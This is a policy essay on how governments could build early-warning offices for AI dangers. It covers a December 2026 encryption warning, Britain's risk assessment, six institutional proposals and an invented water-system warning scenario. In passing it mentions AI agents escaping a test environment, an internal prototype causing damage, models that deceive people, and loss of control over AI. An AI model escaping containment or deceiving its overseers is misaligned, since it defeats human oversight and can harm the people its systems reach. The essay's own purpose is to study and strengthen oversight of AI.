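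Members of the euro had agreed to keep their budget deficits below 3% of national income, and any country that broke the limit faced a formal procedure that could end in fines. France and Germany both broke it. Nobody seriously disputed the figures, but in November 2003 the finance ministers voted to suspend the procedure. The European Court of Justice annulled part of their decision the next year, and the governments then loosened the rules. The trigger was clear and public, but the ministers who had to enforce it came from the countries it was supposed to restrain.

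AI companies that set their own triggers have the same conflict of interest. Mengesha and colleagues warn that commercial pressure to keep up with rivals tends to override voluntary restraint. They add that published thresholds differ substantially between developers and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. Disagreement about where a threshold lies can also block a joint response, as it has in climate negotiations. The argument between METR and Anthropic over whether research had doubled in speed was a mild case of such disagreement, since both had the same data.

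Governments can keep to a trigger more easily if the first response is small and falls to someone with no reason to resist it. A finance ministry could agree to release money for more testers automatically after a certain test result. It would be much harder to automatically order the withdrawal of a popular model, because the company, its customers and perhaps some of the government's own ministers would probably argue that the threshold did not apply.

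### The encryption warning of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes, and two other agencies announced in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. They said the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that each had found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the US government.

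The companies are withholding the dates and the methods, so outsiders cannot measure exactly how fast officials moved. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Reuters, via Geo News, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused its AI research on cryptography in October and Google in November, both at the NSA's request. If the discoveries prompted the first pause, the NSA had known about them for at least a month before it warned the public.

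It used some of that time to tell others. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre heard of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The Centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was "new" and "valid". Eight large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, had backed the American call on the day it came out (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Australia had no such channel to the company involved in the Medicare breach, and news of that breach took 92 days to reach its prime minister's office.

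### What the agencies did

The NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Under the guidance, operators should find and remove several methods that the government has not approved, and may use larger versions of established ones as a stopgap where they cannot yet upgrade. The NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, which is a reason to hurry even if nobody can exploit the encryption's weaknesses today.

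Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own move from several years away to the first half of 2027. Britain kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the most important systems, but Whitehouse said that anyone who thought it was optional was wrong.

All this was possible because the remedy had been ready for some time. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), issued in October by the US standards agency NIST, had already identified the vulnerable standards and their replacements. The new methods rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. A presidential order in June had set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for the rest. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) notes that national security systems had an earlier deadline of 1 January. Whitehouse said that about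 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection.

Officials therefore had to decide only how fast to do something that they were going to do anyway. This makes a great difference to the rule for acting. Suppose that the whole move costs 100, but that doing it a few years early adds only 10. If the possible loss is 1,000 and the new encryption would prevent 80% of it, a government starting from nothing should act at a probability of 12.5%. A government that has already committed itself to the move should speed it up at 1.25%. (These figures are invented.)

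The warning also went straight from the people who had made the discovery to the agency best able to check it. The public had much more trouble making sense of the news. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) describes two weeks of rumours before the announcement, including false claims that RSA, one of the most widely used encryption methods, had been broken. Then on 30 November Anthropic published a separate, theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards. Cryptographers judged it harmless, but anyone who followed the news casually heard on Monday that AI had found a problem with the new encryption and on Wednesday that everyone should switch to it at once. Officials avoided most of this noise, in Wohlstetter's sense of the word, because they did not have to learn of the danger from the news.

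### The price of secrecy

In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security researcher Soghoian (2026) objects that the government named no algorithms, so organisations had to work from hints. One respected engineer inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be an attack on certain elliptic curves, which protect much of the web. Cloudflare's chief executive advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, fell sharply. NIST (2026) issued its own statement late on 3 December, but Soghoian says it promised a faster timetable for retiring old methods without explaining what was wrong with them.

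He also fears that a rushed upgrade will be more expensive than a planned one and may take important systems down. The agencies presumably kept quiet to avoid guiding attackers, which is a good reason, at least for a while. But a hospital with a hundred systems and a small budget needs to know which to fix first, and it can't work that out from "as soon as possible". Nobody yet knows how many organisations will move faster because of the warning. So far the warning has quickly led to guidance and promises, but the upgrades will take years.

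The aftermath could also weaken the next warning, because such pauses give companies another reason to avoid looking for dangers or to delay reporting them. The NSA is considering rules that would let it see significant findings first and require security clearances for sensitive work, according to Geo News. One of the story's sources said that the pause had already set Anthropic back by nearly two months. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the government was right to decide such matters. Soghoian replied that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that foreign companies would carry on with the research.

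### What Britain's risk assessment leaves out

Few AI dangers have a remedy as complete as post-quantum encryption. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, existing institutions could absorb parts of a biological attack or a cyberattack without special preparation, but were much less ready for a loss of control over AI. Work on the missing remedies has to start years before they are needed, but Britain's official list of dangers gives departments little reason to begin.

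The National Security Risk Assessment ranks emerging dangers by likelihood and impact, but only if they could arise within two years and have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so each year. The two-year limit is the more serious problem for AI. A danger might be impossible for three years but have a 10% chance of arising in the fourth, and the response might take three years to build. The government should then start building it within a year, but the danger will not enter the assessment until a year after that.

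Post-quantum encryption shows the benefit of acting early on a distant threat. NIST invited proposals for post-quantum methods in 2016 and published the first finished standards in 2024. In 2016, a quantum computer that could break ordinary encryption was far more than two years away, and it still seems to be. If NIST had acted only on threats expected within two years, the agencies would have had no standards to recommend in December 2026.

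There is a case for the limit, because forecasts become unreliable after a year or two and a list of everything that might happen by 2040 would be too long to use. If AI's hacking ability doubles every 4.7 months, it will grow more than thirtyfold in two years, and predictions beyond that are little better than guesses. But governments can prepare for a risk without a precise forecast. Work on new encryption started before anyone knew when the first useful quantum computer would arrive.

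The likelihood limit causes a different problem because it does not depend on the size of the loss. A measure that cost £1 million a year and would halve the damage from a £1 trillion disaster would be worth buying at a yearly probability of 1 in 500,000, well below the limit. A danger can also fall below the limit when it is divided into narrow scenarios. Twenty ways of losing control of an AI system, each with a probability of 0.8 in 100,000, would all fall short, although their combined probability is about 16 in 100,000.

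Even an AI danger that is likely and close might not get an emergency plan in Britain. The risk assessment needs an estimate of likelihood, and AI experts' estimates differ by orders of magnitude. The British system also treats AI as a chronic risk, a long-term pressure that makes other problems worse, rather than an acute one that could strike on a particular day. That classification is reasonable for AI's effect on jobs or misinformation but poorly suited to an AI agent that breaks into a government network over a weekend.

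Another British exercise, the National Capabilities Assessment, could fill part of the gap. In 2026 it reviewed all 23 of the government's capabilities for responding to emergencies, and for the first time a "red team" challenged the results. Officials don't have to agree on how likely an AI disaster is before testing whether they could shut down a data centre or warn hospitals. They would still have to choose which emergencies to test against, and they could easily overlook a danger that was never in the risk assessment.

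## How should an AI warning office be set up?

An AI warning office needs a law that makes it permanent, a right to see companies' test results, and one senior official who must respond to its warnings. None of the six main proposals has all three, but they could be combined fairly well because they concentrate on different steps of early warning. Five are for the United States, and the sixth takes most of its examples from Britain.

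### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

*An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024), from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is the oldest proposal. It suggests a clearinghouse, an office that receives reports that a model can do something dangerous and passes them to people who can reduce the danger. Congress would put it in the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Companies would have to report the results of their dangerous-capability tests on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Outside researchers could report voluntarily.

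The office's staff would judge how serious each report was and send it to a working group led by the agency that knew most about the danger, such as the Energy Department for nuclear weapons. The group would check the finding and organise the response. If hundreds or thousands of people might die, the president and the National Security Council would take over. The office would have 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. At 1,000 reports, each employee would handle more than one a week, which is manageable if they only sort reports and do not test models themselves.

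For *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, the longer study behind this proposal, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) interviewed 66 experts from government, industry and research and identified reasons why people who find a danger may keep quiet. Companies feared leaks of their trade secrets. A researcher who showed that a model could work out nuclear secrets might break the laws on handling them. Others did not know whom to tell, and no agency was clearly responsible for models that act on their own or deceive people.

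In the study's example of a successful warning, a company finds during training that its model can attack power or water systems. It tells the government, and agencies use the model to find and fix weaknesses before a foreign rival has an equally capable one. Companies did something similar without a clearinghouse in the encryption case of December 2026, because the NSA was the obvious agency to call. A clearinghouse would help more with loss of control, where no agency is the obvious one to call. But the study suggests that the main responder there might be the developer, in which case the company that caused the problem would also be in charge of fixing it.

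The proposal has lost some of its legal basis since 2024. The bureau was a natural choice because a presidential order already required companies to report to it, but President Trump revoked that order in 2025. According to *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), neither the bureau nor the government's AI testing centre can now demand such reports.

### A weekly council

Jen Easterly's proposal in the Oman Observer focuses much more on the person who has to decide. Every week, technical leaders from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI would meet the government's top intelligence and security officials. They would share incidents and near misses, newly discovered abilities, and intelligence about foreign laboratories. They would then work out the most dangerous plausible explanation and what to do if it were true. Their classified assessment would go to one senior White House official,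 who could order more tests, start an emergency response or take the matter to the president.

Easterly says setting this up would not require a new agency or law. When she ran the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the agency brought rival companies and officials together to share information about threats. She says that effort was hard and imperfect, and that it lacked regular meetings and an official who had to act on the results.

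Easterly's council would be the quickest of the six options to start, and an official would read its work from the first week, whereas the intelligence agencies' prediction market never really had a reader. But a president who lost interest could end the council just as quickly. It would also produce 52 alarming stories a year, because it would be asked every week for the most dangerous plausible explanation. Easterly does not mention probabilities, and without them the official could not tell which stories needed action and might soon stop reading.

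### A national testing centre

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a much larger version of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Its 80 to 150 technical staff would test models themselves and judge what the results meant. A law would make the director the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council. The director could call emergency meetings of the council's committees and put warnings in the President's Daily Brief, where one former official had wanted crowd forecasts to appear.

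The centre would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. CAISI's budget in mid-2025 was $10 million. The new centre would need very secure computers, because some tests require a complete copy of a model, which foreign governments would try to steal. These computers might need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its Llama models.

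The plan gives the director excellent access to the president but no power to demand a model from a company. It leaves the question of that power to a government study. It also doesn't say who must act once the director has issued a warning.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would partly solve the problem of access. The most capable models would have to go through the centre's tests before release, and certified outside assessors would regularly examine the models that companies use internally. But the centre could only recommend safeguards, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. OpenAI has an obvious interest in these limits, and it also wants the federal rules to replace state laws on the same risks. Its proposed duty to report incidents covers "deployed models", which might have excluded the internal prototype that did most of the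 damage at Hugging Face about six weeks after the proposal.

### Rules borrowed from banking

Mehta would make AI companies apply stricter safeguards to riskier models, much as regulators made banks hold more capital against riskier loans after the 2008 financial crisis. The scheme covers models that companies use internally, where existing laws are weakest.

The proposal includes a clearinghouse much like the one above. Companies and outside researchers would report to it, and it would pass each report to a working group of government testers, outside experts and some company staff. Each group would have a prepared list of responses, such as cutting a model off from the network, and would refer the most serious cases to the National Security Council. Clearinghouse staff could also spot patterns that no single company can, for example if the same trick defeated the safeguards of two companies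 in the same month.

The new part is a set of three scores that determine how strict a model's safeguards must be. One estimates how much harm the model could do if it went wrong:

compute at risk = C × A × R

C is the computing power used to train the model, A measures how independently it can act, and R measures how many systems and people it can reach. A and R run from 0 to 1. If C is 100, A is 0.8 and R is 0.1, the score is 8. If the company then connects the model to most of its software and R rises to 0.5, the score becomes 40. The safeguards tighten even though the model has not changed. A law that applies only when a company releases a model would not cover this change in reach.

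Another score counts the hours experts have spent testing the model, giving less credit to testers who had little access. An independent team that spent 500 hours on the public version might get credit for only 100. The last score measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. If a model crosses a danger level set in advance, the controls tighten at once.

This is the only proposal in which a measurement automatically leads to a response, but nobody has tried the scores in practice, and they could easily mislead. OpenAI's agents were not supposed to leave their test, so their reach would have looked small until they got out. Mehta would therefore set a minimum reach for highly capable models, but does not say what it should be. Companies could also choose flattering assumptions, as banks did. Mehta would make them disclose a score based on standard assumptions alongside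 their own, but concedes that the numbers could still give false assurance.

### Crowd forecasts and response plans

The FAS memo on crowd forecasting proposes a programme led by the Director of National Intelligence, with a government-funded research centre running the platform. Forecasters would supply and combine the judgements. The officials who helped write the questions would see the answers in their regular briefings and have a simple way to request a forecast. A later review would check whether forecasts had changed any decisions. The programme would work better as part of a warning office than as a substitute for one, because nobody would have to respond to a forecast and the forecasters would have no special access to company data.

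Mengesha and colleagues begin with the response, asking what a government must be able to do in an AI crisis. They describe each ability as an action and a target, such as "contain" and "deployment". Experts would rate these abilities across many scenarios, and officials would learn which ones were missing. In the pilot, mobilising institutions was useful in a wide range of scenarios but could stop the crisis in only 4% of them. Containing a deployed model could do so in 32%, more than any other ability. These ratings are rough, but they suggest that an office needs a few drastic options as well as good coordination.

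Their plan assigns nobody to collect signs of danger or issue warnings, and they acknowledge that it does not set triggers. It does recommend choosing a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance, which most of the other proposals omit.

### Seven tests

The table compares the six proposals, as written, on seven features that helped or hindered earlier warning and forecasting programmes.

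| Test | Clearinghouse | Weekly council | National centre | Banking-style rules | Crowd forecasts | Response planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate and permanent owner | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| A senior user | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Access to company data | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Questions tied to decisions | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
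| Published accuracy | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Triggers with a response | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Likely to survive a public controversy | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |

The last row is the most speculative. A small office that sorts reports is unlikely to cause a scandal, but a secret weekly meeting between intelligence officers and AI executives might. Crowd forecasts would involve no betting, though asking people to forecast a terrorist attack could still attract bad press.

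None of the six proposals does well on published accuracy. The national centre would have outside reviews, and a crowd platform can score its forecasts, but neither proposal includes publishing a complete record of hits, misses and false alarms. Any of the six could easily add one. Without it, an office could be wrong for years before anybody outside noticed, and an accurate office would have little evidence of its accuracy to show Congress when its budget came up.

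### Intelligence agency, standards body or outsider

The US government is already moving its AI safety work closer to the White House and the intelligence agencies. Stan reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the administration's AI task force. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to advise on how the government should handle AI. The task force has also asked the president's science advisers to evaluate risks from cyberattack, biology and poorly controlled models.

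CAISI has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and has become less independent. It is still part of the Commerce Department, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its staff now also answer informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), another version of the same story, adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House.

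There are good reasons to put a warning office in an intelligence agency. The agency would know the most about foreign laboratories, and its reports already reach the president. In the encryption case, the NSA could warn Britain through channels that both countries trusted. But intelligence agencies are not used to sharing details with hospitals and water companies. The public may also suspect them of using safety as an excuse for surveillance. That suspicion had already damaged the office behind the Pentagon's market.

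Companies may find it easier to confide in a standards body. O'Brien and colleagues point out that CAISI's parent agency is not a regulator, so a company has less to fear from telling it about a problem. A standards body can also publish its methods. However, it is far from the people who make decisions and easy to neglect. The Federation of American Scientists describes CAISI's funding as precarious and its budget as about a tenth of its British counterpart's.

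An organisation outside government, such as METR, can contradict both companies and ministers. But it sees only what companies choose to show it, and no official has to read its reports.

The best compromise is probably an office in the Commerce Department, created by its own law, with its own budget and a few staff on loan from the intelligence agencies. It should have a legal right to send warnings straight to the White House, with a copy to the relevant committees of Congress. The White House should not control the office's findings. An administration that has publicly praised an AI company may not want to hear that the company's newest model is dangerous, and the copy to Congress would make such a warning harder to suppress.

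### Secret or open

Secrecy encourages companies to report and gives defenders time to prepare before attackers learn that a new kind of attack is possible. But it also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the withheld information, and the people who must respond need details, which many organisations lacked after the encryption warning.

An office can keep its evidence secret and still publish how it works. It could announce its indicators, triggers and testing methods in advance, and report each year how its forecasts turned out. It could also publish every warning after 12 months unless the official who received it explained to Congress why it must stay secret. Legislators would then hear uncomfortable questions about the office's work from the office before an opponent raised them.

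Openness would also protect companies from the government. Mehta warns that officials could use a reporting system to spy on AI companies, demand secret access to their products or punish those out of political favour. Suggested remedies include a law limiting how officials may use the data, and an expiry date after which the office would close unless Congress renewed it. This would stop an abusive office from continuing by default, but it would also let opponents end a good one by doing nothing. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a five-year term with an outside review after three years, which seems a reasonable balance.

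### Company staff as members or sources

Company staff know more about the newest models than anyone in government. If they belonged to the council, as Easterly proposes, they could explain a strange result the same day, and officials would already know and trust them when an urgent warning came. Her experience at CISA suggests that fierce competitors will cooperate on security.

A council member from an AI company has reason to play down her company's dangers and emphasise those of its rivals. She would also learn which companies the government was worried about. METR and Anthropic disagreed over whether Anthropic's research had doubled in speed, and a council that included Anthropic would have found it awkward to side with METR. Mehta proposes that company staff serve in rotation and stand aside when a case involves their employer. This removes the most obvious conflict, but there are so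 few frontier companies that a finding about one usually affects the others.

The office would do better to treat company staff as sources when it judges a danger. They could present evidence and answer questions, then leave before the office settles on a probability. They should return for the response, because often only the company can change or switch off its model.

Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let industry leaders create a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Such a body could write good technical standards because its members would know the technology, but it should not decide whether one of those members has crossed a trigger.

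### Points or money

Rewarding forecasters with points avoids most of the objections to betting on disasters, but money may persuade people to research obscure questions that nobody would study for fun. An office can get much of that benefit, without anyone earning more if a disaster happens, by paying forecasters for their time, as the Good Judgment Project did.

A large prize for the most accurate forecaster would be a mistake. If a hundred people compete for one prize, someone who believes an event has a 70% chance may be more likely to win if she says 95%, because a bold forecast that proves right will stand out. Her exaggeration would make the office's forecast worse.

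### A number or an explanation

Officials can easily compare a single probability with a trigger and score it later, but they cannot work out from it alone what to do. A written assessment can explain the cause and what would change the conclusion, though officials may interpret the same words very differently.

A warning should contain both a numerical forecast and an explanation. When the number reaches a set trigger, a small response, such as more testing, should start automatically. An official should read the explanation before ordering anything expensive. The warning should also include the most worrying forecast and the reason for it.

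### An invented warning

This example is invented, including the company and all the numbers. Suppose Congress has created an office like the one described above, and the law requires the Deputy National Security Advisor to answer the office's warnings. One of the office's indicators is how often a model succeeds in a simulated attack on a water company's control system. The trigger is success in half of all attempts.

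Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, recommends that developers share early signs of a dangerous ability as soon as they find them, long before the ability reaches a red line. The office therefore also requires a report when a model succeeds in a fifth of attempts. Northlake, a developer, reported such a model in the spring. Since then, the office has asked forecasters about attacks on water systems, and CISA has estimated the cost of possible responses.

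- **Monday, 9:00.** Northlake's new model succeeds in 6 of 10 attempts. This reaches the trigger, which automatically delays the model's release for 14 days and pays for government tests.
- **Monday, 16:00.** Northlake sends its report to the office, well within the 24-hour limit.
- **Wednesday, 12:00.** Government testers have run the attack 50 times, and the model has succeeded 27 times. The true success rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 67%, but it is clearly higher than the spring model's 20%.
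- **Wednesday, 18:00.** Twelve forecasters separately estimate the chance that, if the government does nothing, an AI-assisted attack will cut off water to more than 100,000 people within a year. Their median has risen from 2% to 5%. One says 20%, because she thinks many water companies use the same remote-access software.
- **Thursday, 12:00.** CISA confirms that 300 of them do. The forecasters revise their estimates, and the median rises to 8%.
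- **Thursday, 15:00.** The Deputy National Security Advisor receives one page with the probability, the reasons, the highest forecast and two possible responses.
- **Friday, 11:00.** She orders CISA to help the 300 companies fix the software.

The decision comes just over four days after the test. The law requires the decision-maker to answer the warning by acting, refusing in writing, or asking for a particular piece of evidence by a fixed date.

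Her choice depends on the costs. An attack would do $2 billion of damage. Fixing the software would cost $30 million and prevent 40% of that damage on average, so it is worth doing if the chance of an attack is above about 4%. The forecast has risen from 2% to 8%, so the fix is now worth the money. Shutting down remote access at every water company for a year would cost $400 million and prevent 70% of the damage. That would cost $370 million more than fixing the software and prevent another $600 million of damage if an attack happened, so it would make sense only if the chance of an attack were above about 62%.

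The least certain figure may be the 40% of damage that the fix is expected to prevent. If the fix would prevent only 10%, the threshold rises to 15% and she should refuse. The office should therefore spend Thursday afternoon asking engineers how well the fix works.

She gives CISA three months because recent open-weight models have matched the hacking ability of closed ones after four to seven months. Northlake can release its model after the 14 days, but agrees to limit the model's hacking functions to approved security staff until the work is finished.

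The office cannot fairly score the 8% forecast, because the fix may prevent an attack, so it also asks questions that will have clear answers. The forecasters give a 60% chance that another company's model will pass the same test within three months, and a 45% chance that an open-weight model will pass it within six. They give only a 55% chance that at least 240 of the 300 water companies will fix their software by the deadline. The Deputy can act on that last forecast immediately by giving CISA more engineers.
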